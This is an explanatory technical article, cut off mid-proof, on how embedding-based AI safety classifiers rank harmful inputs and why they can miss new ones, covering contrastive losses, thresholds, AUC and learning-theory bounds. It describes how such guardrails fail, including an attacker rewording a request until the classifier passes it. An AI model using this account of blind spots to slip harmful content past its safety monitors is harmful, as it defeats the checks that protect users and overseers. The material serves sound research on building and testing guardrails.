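# Whether learned similarity judgements carry over to new harmful inputs in AI safety classifiers

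## How similarity-based safety classifiers work

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail, is a model that decides whether an AI system's inputs or outputs are harmful. It runs alongside a chatbot or an agent (a model that acts through tools). *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes guardrails as routers that block some inputs, pass others and defer the rest for review.

Many guardrails are language models that read a text and output a verdict. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists several from NVIDIA, Alibaba and university groups that classify text as "safe" or "unsafe" under a stated set of risk categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that instead reason from whatever policy the developer supplies at the time of use. According to *SafePyramid* (2026), this is appealing because an organisation can change what the guardrail blocks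 by editing the policy text, without retraining the model.

A similarity-based safety classifier turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and judges the text by how close that vector lies to the vectors of texts that people have already labelled harmful or harmless. It has no written policy, so the labelled examples are its only definition of harm, and a developer covers a new kind of harm by adding examples of it. Such a classifier can be small and fast, which matters when it has to check every message. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), according to TechInformed, says that classifiers trained on large labelled sets can still beat policy-reading models on some complex risks, and that policy-reading models can need too much compute and time to run constantly. But a similarity-based classifier learns its measure of closeness from particular examples, and people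 who misuse AI systems keep producing texts unlike any of them. Its accuracy on those texts depends on whether the learned measure still works for kinds of text that nobody has labelled.

### From text to vector

An encoder is a function $f$ that turns a text $x$ into a vector $z = f(x)$, called the text's embedding. The encoder is usually a pretrained transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models. A transformer produces one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a pooling step merges them into one. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tried the average of the token vectors, their maximum in each coordinate, and the vector of a single special token, and made the average the default. Pham and colleagues use a weighted average with learned weights.

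The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity $s(u,v)$ is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for opposite ones. Most systems scale every embedding to length 1, which makes cosine similarity equal to the dot product. Since $\|u-v\|^2 = 2-2s(u,v)$ for these scaled vectors, sorting neighbours by ordinary distance or by cosine similarity gives the same order.

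A pretrained transformer needs further training before its outputs measure similarity well. Reimers and Gurevych compared cosine similarities with human ratings of how alike two sentences are, on seven datasets. Averaging the outputs of BERT, a widely used transformer, gave a rank correlation of 54.8 (where 100 is perfect agreement), while averaging older word vectors gave 61.3. After training on labelled sentence pairs, the same network reached 74.9. The encoder's measure of similarity therefore depends on which comparisons people chose for its training.

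Encoding each text separately greatly reduces computation. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours when BERT processed every pair together, and about 5 seconds with separate embeddings. A safety classifier can likewise encode its known examples once, store the embeddings, and run the encoder once for each new input.

Encoding two texts separately can be less accurate on unfamiliar topics than reading them together, as Reimers and Gurevych found using arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. When training and test data shared topics, their encoder scored 74.1, about level with BERT reading both arguments together (74.8). When they trained on two topics and tested on the third, the encoder fell to 50.7 and BERT to 57.2. They explain that BERT can compare two arguments word by word, while the encoder has to put a sentence from an unfamiliar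 topic in the right place without seeing what it will be compared with. Two training topics are very few, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about encoders trained on broad data, but a safety classifier faces the same difficulty with a new kind of harm.

### From vector to decision

The simplest decision rule is nearest neighbours. The classifier finds the $k$ stored examples most similar to the new input, and its score is the share of them labelled harmful. With $k=1$, it copies the label of the closest example. The rule needs no further training. A new example takes effect as soon as it is added, but only on inputs that have it among their $k$ nearest examples. If it is mislabelled, it distorts the scores of those inputs.

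Instead of storing every example, a classifier can keep a few prototypes, vectors that each stand for a group of known examples and are usually their average. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, do this for jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They sort the harmful and the harmless examples separately into clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a prototype. Write $d_h(z)$ for the cosine distance, $1-s$, from the input to the nearest harmful prototype, and $d_b(z)$ for the distance to the nearest harmless one. A two-class softmax turns the two distances into a score between 0 and 1:

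$$p(\text{harmful}\mid z)=\frac{e^{-d_h(z)/T}}{e^{-d_h(z)/T}+e^{-d_b(z)/T}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{(d_h(z)-d_b(z))/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how sharply the score moves from 0 to 1 but doesn't change the order of the scores. As the right-hand form shows, the score depends only on the difference between the distances. An input at distances 0.1 and 0.2 from the two nearest prototypes therefore gets the same score as one at distances 1.1 and 1.2, even though the second input is unlike any of the classifier's prototypes. A developer who wants the classifier to abstain on strange inputs (to block them or send them to a person or a stronger model instead of classifying them) has to look at the distances themselves.

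A linear classifier on the embedding is the third common rule:

$$p(\text{harmful}\mid z)=\sigma(w\cdot z+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A linear classifier learns its weights $w$ and offset $b$ from labelled embeddings, often with the encoder frozen. With one prototype per class, $\mu_h$ and $\mu_b$, and all vectors at length 1, the difference $d_b-d_h$ equals $z\cdot(\mu_h-\mu_b)$, so the prototype rule is also a linear classifier, with $w=(\mu_h-\mu_b)/T$ and $b=0$. The class averages determine its weights, whereas a fitted classifier can give more weight to whichever directions best separate the labels. Fitting those weights requires labelled data. Qiu and Li, for example, set aside a separate portion of each dataset to fit their linear classifier.

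All of these rules produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the classifier flags an input. Qiu and Li test thresholds from 0.10 to 0.90 in steps of 0.05 on a validation set and keep the most accurate one. Their validation examples come from the same dataset as their training examples, as is normal practice, so the threshold is also fitted to that dataset.

### How the encoder learns what is similar

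Learning a distance from examples is older than deep networks. Bellet, Habrard and Sebban (2013), in *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data*, date its real start to 2002, when Eric Xing and colleagues posed it as a convex optimisation problem. Those early methods in effect learned a linear map to apply before measuring ordinary distance. They were trained, as methods are now, on pairs that should be close, pairs that should be far apart, and triplets, in which an anchor should be more similar to one item (the positive) than to another (the negative). Face recognition systems then replaced the linear map with a deep network, and sentence encoders applied the method to text. Training that puts similar items close together and dissimilar ones far apart is called contrastive training.

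Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained their face encoder on triplets. With cosine similarity, the triplet loss for anchor $a$, positive $p$ and negative $n$ is

$$L_{\text{triplet}}=\max\bigl(0,\; s(a,n)-s(a,p)+m\bigr)$$

where the margin $m$ is how much farther the negative must lie from the anchor than the positive does. (Schroff and colleagues used squared distance and a margin of 0.2, which comes to 0.1 in cosine similarity.) The loss rewards the right order with some room to spare. Once a triplet has that room its loss is exactly zero and it has no further influence on training. Most random triplets soon reach that state, so Schroff and colleagues searched batches of around 1,800 faces for negatives that still violated the margin. The margin needs care as well. *QureRadEmbed* (2026), which describes an encoder for radiology reports, notes that a small margin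 leaves many triplets inactive while a large one demands an unrealistic gap between reports that really are alike.

The triplet loss doesn't specify how similar the anchor and the positive must be in absolute terms, or how the members of a class should be arranged relative to one another. Schroff and colleagues considered this an advantage because the images of one person could spread out over a surface instead of having to shrink to a point.

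The supervised contrastive loss of Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compares each anchor with a whole batch of examples at once:

$$L_{\text{SupCon}}=\sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

$P(i)$ is the set of other examples in the batch with the same label as the anchor $i$, $A(i)$ is everything in the batch except $i$, and $\tau$ is a temperature, which Khosla and colleagues set to 0.1. The fraction is the share of the anchor's total exponentiated similarity that comes from one positive. Khosla and colleagues show that the triplet loss is a special case of this loss, with one positive and one negative per anchor.

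This loss has no margin at which it stops pulling examples of the same class together. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) proved that, if the classes are equal in size and the encoder is flexible enough to put any training example anywhere, the loss is lowest when each class has shrunk to a single point and the points are evenly spaced on a sphere. With only two classes, harmful and harmless, the points sit at opposite ends of a diameter. At that minimum, all harmful training examples have the same representation, whatever kind of harm they involve.

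The theorem covers only training points. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that an encoder can minimise the loss perfectly, with every training class at a single point, and still not bring test examples of the same class together. The solution with the smallest weights does bring them together. Where the encoder places a new input therefore depends partly on which solution the training algorithm finds. The experiments of Khosla and colleagues also suggest some caution. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their loss scored 78.7%, against 78.2% for ordinary classification training with the same network. That small lead disappeared after further training on each of twelve other image datasets, where their loss averaged 84.3% and ordinary training averaged 84.7%.

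A safety classifier's designer also has to decide which pairs of texts count as positive. Pham and colleagues rewrite each safety case as a prompt, a conversation and a log of an agent's actions, and count two versions as a positive pair only if they come from the same case and have the same label. Qiu and Li count any two harmful texts as a positive pair. This is a much stronger requirement, because a request for malware has to end up closer to a request for poison than to an ordinary programming question.

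Qiu and Li train with CoSENT, a ranking loss, meaning one that penalises similarities in the wrong order whatever their exact values. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *CoSENT*, define it over pairs of texts:

$$L_{\text{CoSENT}}=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{\text{sim}(i,j)>\text{sim}(k,l)}\exp\bigl[\lambda\,(s(k,l)-s(i,j))\bigr]\Bigr)$$

The sum runs over all cases in the batch where the pair $(i,j)$ is labelled more similar than the pair $(k,l)$, and $\lambda$ is 20. The two pairs need not share an anchor, so this loss, unlike the triplet loss, puts similarities from across the space on one scale.

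*Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) contrasts CoSENT, which supervises only the order of similarities, with fitting each cosine to its label, which fixes the absolute level of similarity. Huang and colleagues argue that labels are too crude for that, since two sentences labelled "dissimilar" may share their topic and nearly all their words. They tested a loss that pushes dissimilar pairs down to a fixed cosine. On PAWS, a dataset with many sentence pairs that differ by a few swapped words, the rank correlation was 6.5 when the target was −1 and 75.2 when it was 0.9. A harmful request and a harmless one can be very similar in the same way, so the argument also applies to safety classifiers.

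The CoSENT loss depends only on differences between similarities, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it. Once two similarities are in the right order, their contribution to the loss shrinks quickly as the gap between them grows. A gap of 0.2 adds $e^{-4}\approx 0.018$ to the sum in the loss, and a gap of 0.5 adds less than 0.0001. The training objective therefore doesn't provide a sensible threshold, which has to be set afterwards using labelled data.

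None of these losses contains a term for a text outside the training set. *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues, 2019) studies the purest version of the problem, in which the items have no content and the only data are answers to triplet questions. An item that appears in no question therefore has no position. An encoder, by contrast, computes positions from text, so it returns a vector for any input, including those whose positions its training comparisons do not constrain.

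### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an encoder maps two harmful training texts to $h_1=(1,0)$ and $h_2=(0.8,0.6)$ and a harmless one to $b=(0,1)$. All three vectors have length 1, so their dot products equal their cosine similarities. The similarity is 0.8 between the two harmful texts, 0 between $h_1$ and $b$, and 0.6 between $h_2$ and $b$.

These texts allow two triplets, one anchored at each harmful text. With a margin of 0.3, the losses are

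$$\text{anchor } h_1:\ \max(0,\;0-0.8+0.3)=0 \qquad\quad \text{anchor } h_2:\ \max(0,\;0.6-0.8+0.3)=0.1$$

Both triplets are in the right order, though the one at $h_2$ falls short of the full margin. The other losses are also small, at about 0.018 for CoSENT and about 0.13 for the supervised contrastive loss with $\tau=0.1$.

The encoder maps a new harmful text to $(-0.6,0.8)$. Its similarity is −0.6 to $h_1$, 0 to $h_2$ and 0.8 to the harmless text $b$, so nearest neighbours classifies it as harmless. The prototype rule does too. The average of the harmful texts points along $(0.9,0.3)$, at a cosine distance of 1.32 from the new text, while the harmless prototype is at a distance of 0.2. With $T=1$, this gives a harmfulness score of 0.25. The encoder got every training comparison right, but training never tested whether the new text is more like $h_2$ than like $b$, which is the comparison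 that matters here.

More training on the same texts may not help the classifier recognise a new harmful text. Even if training moves both harmful texts to $(1,0)$ and the harmless one to $(-1,0)$, the ideal arrangement that Graf and colleagues describe, a new harmful text that stays at $(-0.6,0.8)$ is still closer to the harmless text.

Two linear classifiers can label every training text correctly and still disagree about a new text, so the training data alone can't determine which is right. The line with $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0$ separates the training texts by the widest gap. The values of $w\cdot z+b$ are 2 and 1 for the harmful texts, −1 for the harmless one and −2 for the new text, so the classifier labels the new text harmless. With $w=(-3,-11)$ and $b=10$, the training texts get 7, 1 and −1, which are again all correct, but the new text gets 3 and the classifier flags it as harmful.

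The example exaggerates the danger because it uses only two dimensions and three texts. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and pretraining on large amounts of text is often enough to place a new harmful request near old ones. The example shows that the failure is possible even with perfect training comparisons, but how often it happens has to be measured.

### Miss rate, false alarm rate and AUC

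Suppose a classifier scores two harmful inputs at 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones at 0.5 and 0.2. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it passes as harmless, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Both depend on the threshold:

| Flag scores of at least | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0% |

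The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here, the two harmful inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and the two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, which makes four harmful–harmless pairs. The harmful input scores higher in three of the four, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUC is 0.75.

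To compute an AUC for a language model that answers in words, researchers must first extract a numerical score from it. When Qiu and Li tested Llama Guard 3, a guardrail from Meta, they counted any output that began with "unsafe" as a harmful verdict, but they needed a separate continuous score for the AUC.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the natural measure of whether a learned ranking carries over to new inputs. But a working classifier uses a single threshold, and it can miss more harmful inputs even when the ranking carries over. If inputs from a new source got exactly half the scores above (0.45 and 0.2 for the harmful ones, 0.25 and 0.1 for the harmless ones), the AUC would still be 0.75, but with the threshold at 0.6, the miss rate would rise from 50% to 100%.

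## What it means to rank an unseen harmful input correctly

People who say that a similarity-based classifier works on unseen inputs may mean any of three things:

- The similarity order is right: given an anchor and two other texts, the encoder places the anchor closer to the one that people judge more similar.
- The harm ranking is right: every harmful input scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1.
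- The threshold is right: all the harmful inputs score above a threshold that the developer fixed beforehand, and all the harmless ones score below it.

A correct threshold implies a correct harm ranking, but a correct similarity order doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, and a correct ranking doesn't guarantee a correct threshold. Suppose a classifier stores one harmful and one harmless text, and two new inputs have these cosine similarities to them:

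| New input | Similarity to stored harmful text | Similarity to stored harmless text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Harmless | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

Each new input is more similar to the stored text of its own kind, so both triplets anchored at the new inputs are in the right order. Whether the harm ranking is also right depends on the score. *Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes filters that store known unsafe prompts and flag any input that is similar enough to one of them. Scoring by similarity to the harmful text alone ranks the inputs in the wrong order, with 0.7 for the harmless input and 0.5 for the harmful one. Subtracting the similarity to the harmless text corrects the order, giving 0.2 for the harmful input and −0.2 for the harmless one. But if the developer had set the threshold at 0.3 because harmful validation inputs scored around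 0.6, the classifier would still let the new harmful input through.

Both failures occur with real data. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, scored chatbot responses by their similarity to the average safe response, a rule that a published detector already used. He kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response, so that topic could not reveal which responses were safe. Across four encoders and two datasets with human labels, the AUC was between 0.46 and 0.55, about what guessing would give. Scoring responses along the direction from the average unsafe embedding to the average safe one raised the AUC to between 0.59 and 0.74. But this score was still useless as a filter on one of the datasets, BeaverTails, where a threshold set to let through at most 5% of unsafe validation responses accepted less than 10% of the safe responses.

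A correct order can't determine the threshold. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* points out that any strictly increasing transformation of an optimal scoring function, such as halving every score, is also optimal. With several datasets, there may be no threshold that works for all of them, even if each is ranked correctly. If harmful and harmless inputs score 0.9 and 0.6 in one dataset but 0.5 and 0.2 in another, the AUC is 1 within each dataset but 0.75 on the pooled data, and every threshold misclassifies at least one input.

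Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold-Consistent Margin Loss for Open-World Deep Metric Learning*, found this problem in image search, where the similarity threshold that works for matching T-shirts may be wrong for coats. Among the most accurate encoders they tested, those with lower error tended to need thresholds that differed more between classes. Better ranking therefore doesn't necessarily make a threshold carry over better from one class to another.

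### Similar in topic or similar in harm

A similarity ranking can be right in one respect, such as topic, and wrong in another, such as harm. Two prompts can be about the same topic but differ in harm, or involve the same harm with almost no words in common.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts made by editing them slightly, such as by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The safe prompt "How do I kill a Python process?" is fairly easy to rank correctly, because its topic is programming and only the word "kill" connects it to violence. An encoder that captures topic will place it among harmless questions.

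Safe and unsafe prompts are harder to separate when they share a topic. Kim and colleagues used eleven general-purpose encoders to measure the similarity between the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest pairs, adding 50 unsafe prompts of their own. They rescaled the similarity so that 0 is the average for two random prompts and 1 means identical embeddings. Pairs that use one word in two different senses averaged 0.42. Pairs that differ in context, such as stealing a car in real life or in the video game GTA 4, averaged 0.59. Pairs that contrast a question about a historical event with a request to justify it averaged 0.64. Each type had 25 short English pairs, so the exact figures matter less than the overall pattern.

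An embedding can contain information about harm even when the safe and unsafe responses in a pair are highly similar. In Kadadekar's data, the average safe and average unsafe responses had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82, and in some cases 0.999, but a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings reached an AUC between 0.63 and 0.86. Safe and unsafe responses differed in directions that contribute little to the overall cosine. *Steering Frozen LLMs* (2026) proposes joining a general embedding to the internal vector of a safety model, so that a linear classifier can use both.

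Kim and colleagues also measured how closely prompts that share a harm are grouped. Such prompts can have little wording in common, as with "What's the best way to bully someone?" and a request for a sarcastic comment that will hurt someone's feelings. For each of 939 unsafe prompts in twelve categories, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same category. Requests for people's private details scored highest, and disinformation, which includes prompts as different as a rumour about 5G networks and a request to post the same comment on thousands of websites, scored lowest. Requests for private details also resemble one another in topic, so such a test may partly measure similarity of topic rather than harm.

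Topic can inflate an AUC in the same way. Kadadekar used only the prompt to predict whether a response was safe. On the full datasets this gave an AUC between 0.68 and 0.83, because some prompts get unsafe responses more often than others. On the prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, the AUC fell to 0.55 or less.

The same request can also appear in different forms. A user may ask a chatbot to reveal protected customer data, or an agent's log may contain a tool call that sends the data to a stranger. The harm is the same, but most of the log is tool names, file contents and intermediate results. When Pham and colleagues tested an existing guardrail's embeddings, the nearest neighbour of a safety case was another version of the same case only 3% of the time.

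The two versions may also deserve different labels. A person labelling the prompt judges whether the request is harmful, while a person labelling the log judges whether the agent did anything harmful, and the agent may have refused. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected about 42,000 responses from seven models to 6,000 prompts. Although 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, fewer than 4% of the exchanges were harmful, mostly because the models had answered malicious prompts safely. A classifier trained on prompt labels can therefore rank prompts perfectly and still be wrong about exchanges.

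### Why one distance cannot serve conflicting judgements

If the anchor is "What's the best way to gut a human?", then "What's the best way to gut a fish?" is closer to it by topic, but the question about bullying is closer by harm. A single distance can produce only one of these rankings, regardless of the encoder's size or the number of examples it learns from.

*Jointly Learning Multiple Measures of Similarities from Triplet Comparisons* (Zhang, Maji and Tomioka, 2015) studied this conflict with pictures of birds. Bird A may resemble bird B in the head and bird C in the back, so annotators who aren't told where to look give contradictory answers. If two kinds of judgement disagree on a share $q$ of comparisons, any single distance learned from the pooled answers must be wrong about one of them on each of those comparisons, so its error rate averaged over the two is at least $q/2$. For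 the birds, agreement between judgements of different body parts was close to 0.5, the level of chance, so the lower bound is near 25%.

Their solution is one shared embedding with a separate distance for each kind of judgement $t$:

$$d_t(x,y)^2=(x-y)^\top L\,M_t\,L^\top(x-y)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the feature vectors of two items. The matrix $L$ maps all items into a common space, and $M_t$ sets how much each direction in that space counts for judgement $t$. On artificial data, pooling all the comparisons into one distance gave the highest error of the methods tested. On aeroplane poses, where the kinds of judgement largely agreed, pooling did better than learning each distance separately but slightly worse than the shared embedding.

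The same conflict arises in safety classifiers when their designers define similarity differently. Qiu and Li treat a request for malware and a request for poison as a positive pair, but Pham and colleagues treat them as a negative pair. An encoder can't satisfy both sets of comparisons with one distance, so we can say whether its similarity order is right only after specifying which judgement the order should match.

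### When a correct answer exists

Some inputs cannot be labelled correctly from the text alone. A worried parent and a poisoner can both ask which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. If their wording is identical, the encoder returns the same vector for both, so no distance measure can separate them.

Ambiguity of this kind puts a ceiling on the AUC. Suppose half of the people who send text A mean harm, a tenth of those who send text B do, and the two texts arrive equally often. Then 5/6 of the harmful inputs are text A, and 9/14 of the harmless inputs are text B. The best possible ranking puts A above B. Counting ties as half, it gives

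$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{9}{14}+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{5}{14}+\tfrac{1}{6}\cdot\tfrac{9}{14}\right)\approx 0.74$$

No classifier that receives only the text can do better, though one that also receives the earlier conversation might.

Annotators have to guess at purposes too. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked people to infer the user's goal and label the harm for 1,275 prompts that an earlier classifier had been unsure about. The annotators' agreement was 0.55 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their labels matched those in WildGuardMix, the source dataset, for 72% of the prompts, so a classifier that reproduced the new labels perfectly would be only 72% accurate on these prompts by the old ones. The prompts were hard by design, so annotators should disagree less on ordinary ones, but unfamiliar harmful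 inputs may well be hard too.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three causes of disagreement between annotators. Annotators may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the whole exchange when the instructions ask about the response. The policy may be ambiguous, as when a ban on offensive language doesn't say whether quoting it in a lesson counts. Or annotators may have different values. Better training or clearer wording can reduce the first two, but a majority vote only hides disagreement over values.

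Policies also differ between operators, and a ranking is correct or incorrect only relative to a policy. A medical service may want its chatbot to answer doctors' questions about lethal drug doses, while a homework service for children may want to block the same questions. The people who label a similarity-based classifier's training data therefore have to apply the policy of the operator who will use the classifier.

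### Grades of novelty

An input can be "unseen" in several ways. The table defines seven grades of novelty by what the input shares with the training data. The examples assume a classifier trained on chat prompts from one public dataset, including requests for scam emails.

| What is new | What it shares with the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison of known inputs | Every text, but not this comparison | Whether a known scam request is more like a known forgery request or a known invoice template |
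| An input from the same source | The process that produced and labelled the texts | A scam request that the developer held back from the same dataset |
| A source | The form, the kind of harm and the policy | A scam request from another company's chat logs |
| A form or interface | The kind of harm and the policy | A log in which an agent sends the scam emails |
| A kind of harm | The form and the policy | A request for help with stalking, when no training example involves stalking |
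| A policy | Possibly the exact text, but not the rule for labelling it | A request for mock scam emails to train staff, which a security firm allows and a bank's chatbot blocks |
| An input chosen by an attacker | Whatever the attacker chooses to keep | A scam request that someone reworded until the classifier passed it |

Real inputs often combine several of these. Pham and colleagues have a separate category for familiar elements in a new combination, such as a log of several agents using tools under an operator-supplied policy.

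The grades describe what has changed, but the size of the change has to be measured separately. *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning* (Milbich, Sinha and colleagues, 2021) measured it for image encoders as the distance between the features of training and test images. For a standard collection of car photographs, the distance was 2.3 when training and test images showed the same car models and only 8.6 when they showed different ones. The hardest splits built from the paper's image collections had distances above 200. Classes with new names can therefore be almost the same as the old ones.

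A dataset from a new source can also contain inputs that were in the training data. Qiu and Li trained on one of four datasets and tested on another, in all twelve combinations. Two of the datasets shared prompts, which leaves ten combinations without known overlap.

Each grade removes an assumption that supports the classifier's decision. For a new comparison of known inputs, the encoder learned to place every text during training, but this particular order was not checked. For a new input from the same source, the encoder must also place a text it was not trained on. This case still assumes that training and later inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, as most guarantees in learning theory do. A new source removes that assumption too, because the process that produces later inputs differs from the one that produced the training data. This difference is called distribution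 shift.

Harmful inputs in a new form may not have the wording and layout that the encoder learned from. With a new kind of harm, there may be no labelled example for the input to be close to. A new policy can change a text's correct label, so the old label can be wrong even for an exact copy of a training example. When there is an attacker, the developer can't assume that inputs arise independently of the classifier, because someone who can watch its decisions can keep searching for inputs it gets wrong, however rare those are in ordinary traffic.

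## Guarantees for new comparisons between inputs already seen

The least novel case is a new comparison between texts that were all used in training. A set of 10,000 texts has about 500 billion possible triplets, so a developer can ask people about only a tiny fraction of them. Learning theory has a nearly complete account of how many answers are enough to predict the rest.

### The learning problem

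Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning*, start from $n$ fixed items and an unknown probability distribution over triplets of them. A learner receives $m$ triplets drawn independently from this distribution, each labelled with which of the other two items is closer to the anchor. It then chooses a distance function, whose error rate is the probability of a wrong answer on another triplet from the same distribution. The sample complexity is the smallest $m$ that gives an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the distribution is.

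The class of distance functions includes every way of assigning a $d$-dimensional vector to each of the $n$ items. Any encoder with $d$ outputs makes one such assignment, so an upper bound for the whole class also holds for these encoders, whatever their architecture.

If annotators contradict one another, no table fits all their answers. The aim is then to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error rate that any table achieves. When the answers mix conflicting kinds of judgement, as with the heads and backs of birds, more data can't reduce that lowest rate.

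The number of triplets the learner needs depends on which combinations of answers a table can produce. Suppose the inputs are a malware request, a poison request, a recipe and an invoice template, and we ask whether each request is closer to the recipe or to the invoice. All four combinations of answers are possible, because either request can be closer to either text. When three comparisons share an anchor, some combinations are impossible. If the malware request is closer to the recipe than to the invoice, and closer to the invoice than to the poison request, it must also be closer to the recipe than to the poison request.

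The VC dimension is the largest number of triplets that the class can answer in every possible way. In any larger set, some combinations of answers are impossible, so known answers can help predict unknown ones. Up to logarithmic factors, the sample complexity is the VC dimension divided by $\varepsilon$ if some table fits all the answers, and divided by $\varepsilon^2$ if none does.

### Counting the possible answers

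With ordinary distance, the answer to a triplet is the sign of

$$P_{xyz}=\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2-\|f(x)-f(z)\|^2,$$

which is negative when the anchor $x$ is closer to $y$. This is a polynomial of degree 2 in the coordinates of the vectors. The whole table has $nd$ coordinates, so we can picture it as a single point in a space of $nd$ dimensions. As the point moves, an answer can change only where one of the polynomials passes through zero. The places where the polynomials equal zero therefore cut the space into regions, and all the answers stay the same within a region.

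Alon and colleagues bound the number of regions with a theorem that Hugh Warren published in 1968. By this theorem, $m$ polynomials of degree 2 in $nd$ variables produce at most $(8em/nd)^{nd}$ regions. Answering $m$ triplets in every possible way requires at least $2^m$ regions. When $m=8nd$, that is $2^{8nd}=256^{nd}$ regions, which exceeds the theorem's maximum of $(64e)^{nd}\approx 174^{nd}$, so the VC dimension is below $8nd$. The same bound holds for cosine similarity.

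The bound can't be much lower. Suppose $d$ of the items are at perpendicular unit vectors $e_1,\dots,e_d$ and the other $n-d$ items are anchors. For each anchor and every $j$ from 2 to $d$, we ask whether the anchor is closer to $e_1$ or to $e_j$. We can produce any set of answers by setting the anchor's first coordinate to 1/2, setting its $j$-th coordinate to 1 if it should be closer to $e_j$ and to 0 if not, and scaling the result to length 1. All $(n-d)(d-1)$ answers can therefore be chosen independently. With 10,000 texts and 768 dimensions, a common size for text encoders, there are just over 7 million such comparisons, and none of their answers can be inferred from the others.

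A learner that assumes only a symmetric distance between items, with no embedding, has a VC dimension of order $n^2$ because of the loop from the malware example. Among $n^2$ triplets, at least $n$ share an anchor. If we draw a line between the two items that each of these triplets compares, we get $n$ lines among at most $n$ items, so some of the lines must form a loop. No distance can make every item on the loop closer to the anchor than the next. Alon and colleagues combine the two cases to get a sample complexity of order $\min(nd,n^2)$ for fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

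They extend this result to the other kinds of comparison that encoders train on:

- With $k$ negatives per anchor instead of one, the upper bound grows by a factor of $\log(k+1)$, which is about 7 for 1,000 negatives.
- Quadruplets, which ask whether one pair is more similar than another pair, have the same bounds as triplets. There are about $n^4$ of them, but each is still the sign of a degree-2 polynomial in the same $nd$ coordinates. The CoSENT loss learns from comparisons of this type.
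- If only membership of a group matters, so that the positive shares the anchor's group and the negative doesn't, the sample complexity is of order $n$. Triplets built from harm labels are of this type.

Alon and colleagues also compared the theory with experiments on images. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch and measured the gap between its training error and its test error. In the experiments closest to the theorem, they picked 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images and took the correct answers from a pretrained network's embeddings. They trained on up to 100,000 triplets and tested on new triplets of the same images. The observed gap stayed within a factor of two of the predicted gap, and both changed in the same way with the number of images. In other experiments, where the positive came from the anchor's class and the negative from another class, the number of output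 dimensions made little difference, as the theory predicts.

The prediction uses a constant, 320, from a textbook estimate, so the match in trend is better evidence than the match in size. Also, the answers in the first set of experiments came from a network, so they never contradict each other the way annotators' answers do.

### With a margin, the dimension stops mattering

Nearly all of the 7 million free comparisons above are between distances that are almost equal. An anchor that must lie near 384 of the 768 items has a cosine similarity of about 0.05 to those items, 0.03 to $e_1$ and 0 to the rest, so the distances differ by only about 1%. People who compare texts usually have larger differences in mind.

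Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin*, study triplets in which the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by a factor of more than $1+\alpha$:

$$\|f(x)-f(z)\|>(1+\alpha)\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|$$

This margin is a ratio, unlike the fixed gap $m$ in the triplet loss. At $\alpha=0.5$, if a positive has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the anchor, the negative's similarity must be below 0.55, and if the positive's similarity is 0.5, the negative's must be below about −0.13.

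Alon and colleagues had shown that the VC dimension with a margin lies between order $n/\alpha$ and order $n\log n/\alpha^2$, and they left the exact order open. Arvanitakis and colleagues proved that it is $n/\alpha^2$ for $\alpha$ up to 1, whatever the number of dimensions. They argue by contradiction, using embeddings on a line:

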